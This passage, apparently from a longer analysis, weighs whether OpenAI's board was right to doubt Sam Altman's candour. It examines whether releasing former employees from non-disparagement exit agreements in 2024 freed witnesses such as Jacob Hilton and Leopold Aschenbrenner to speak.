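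Careless management is only a partial defence to the board's charge. A disorganised person can repeat something false in good faith, so carelessness could explain any false statements without Altman having lied. It is a weaker answer to the complaint that he kept directors uninformed, because a disorganised chief executive would also forget to tell his board things. The directors would then have been right that they could not rely on him for information, even though he was not hiding it.

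### Whether the release let new witnesses speak

The exit agreements may matter less as evidence about Altman than for the criticism they prevented. Before OpenAI began releasing people from them in late May 2024, a lack of complaints from its hundreds of former employees was poor evidence that he was honest, because many of them had promised not to criticise the company. They had always been free to praise him, so the public record was tilted in his favour.

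Jacob Hilton is the best example of a witness the release may have helped. On 24 May, soon after OpenAI announced the release, he wrote that he had signed the agreement "for no other reason than to avoid losing my vested equity" (quoted by Hetzner). In 2026 he told the New Yorker, by name, that the unreviewed launch in India, one of the incidents behind the dismissal, "was kind of completely ignored" (quoted by thezvi). He might have spoken anyway, since he had never thought OpenAI would dare to enforce the agreement, but fear of losing his equity had been enough to make him sign it.

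Other critics spoke out within weeks. Thezvi's *OpenAI #8* summarises an interview in which Leopold Aschenbrenner, formerly of the Superalignment team, said that the compute pledge had been key to recruiting many people and that OpenAI had broken it. His account supports the earlier reports about the pledge, but does not show that the release made the interview possible. Some of the company's best-known critics, such as Kokotajlo, had never signed an exit agreement, so they had always been free to speak.

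The release probably had little effect on the testimony that bears most directly on the charge. A private promise not to criticise a company generally does not excuse a witness from answering truthfully under subpoena, so Musk's lawyers could have questioned Murati and Sutskever about the dismissal without the release. It did not cover Sutskever, because his agreement was mutual. Toner and McCauley were outside directors, and there is no public sign that either had signed the employees' exit papers. The release could still have helped indirectly if former employees who felt free to talk told lawyers whom to question and what to ask.

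Farrow's experience suggests that the agreements were not the main thing keeping people quiet. He and Marantz began their investigation about a year and a half before April 2026, months after the release, yet he told The Verge that people were at first very wary of going on the record. He attributes this mostly to self-interest, since people in the industry can lose business by speaking out, and says that they became much more open as the reporting went on.

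Influential people could also discourage criticism without a contract. According to the New Yorker, as quoted by thezvi, the investor Josh Kushner, an ally of Altman, called Murati after she had left to start her own company and said he was "concerned about" her "reputation". She apparently took this as a veiled threat. Kushner's representative said the account lacked context, and Altman said he was unaware of the call.
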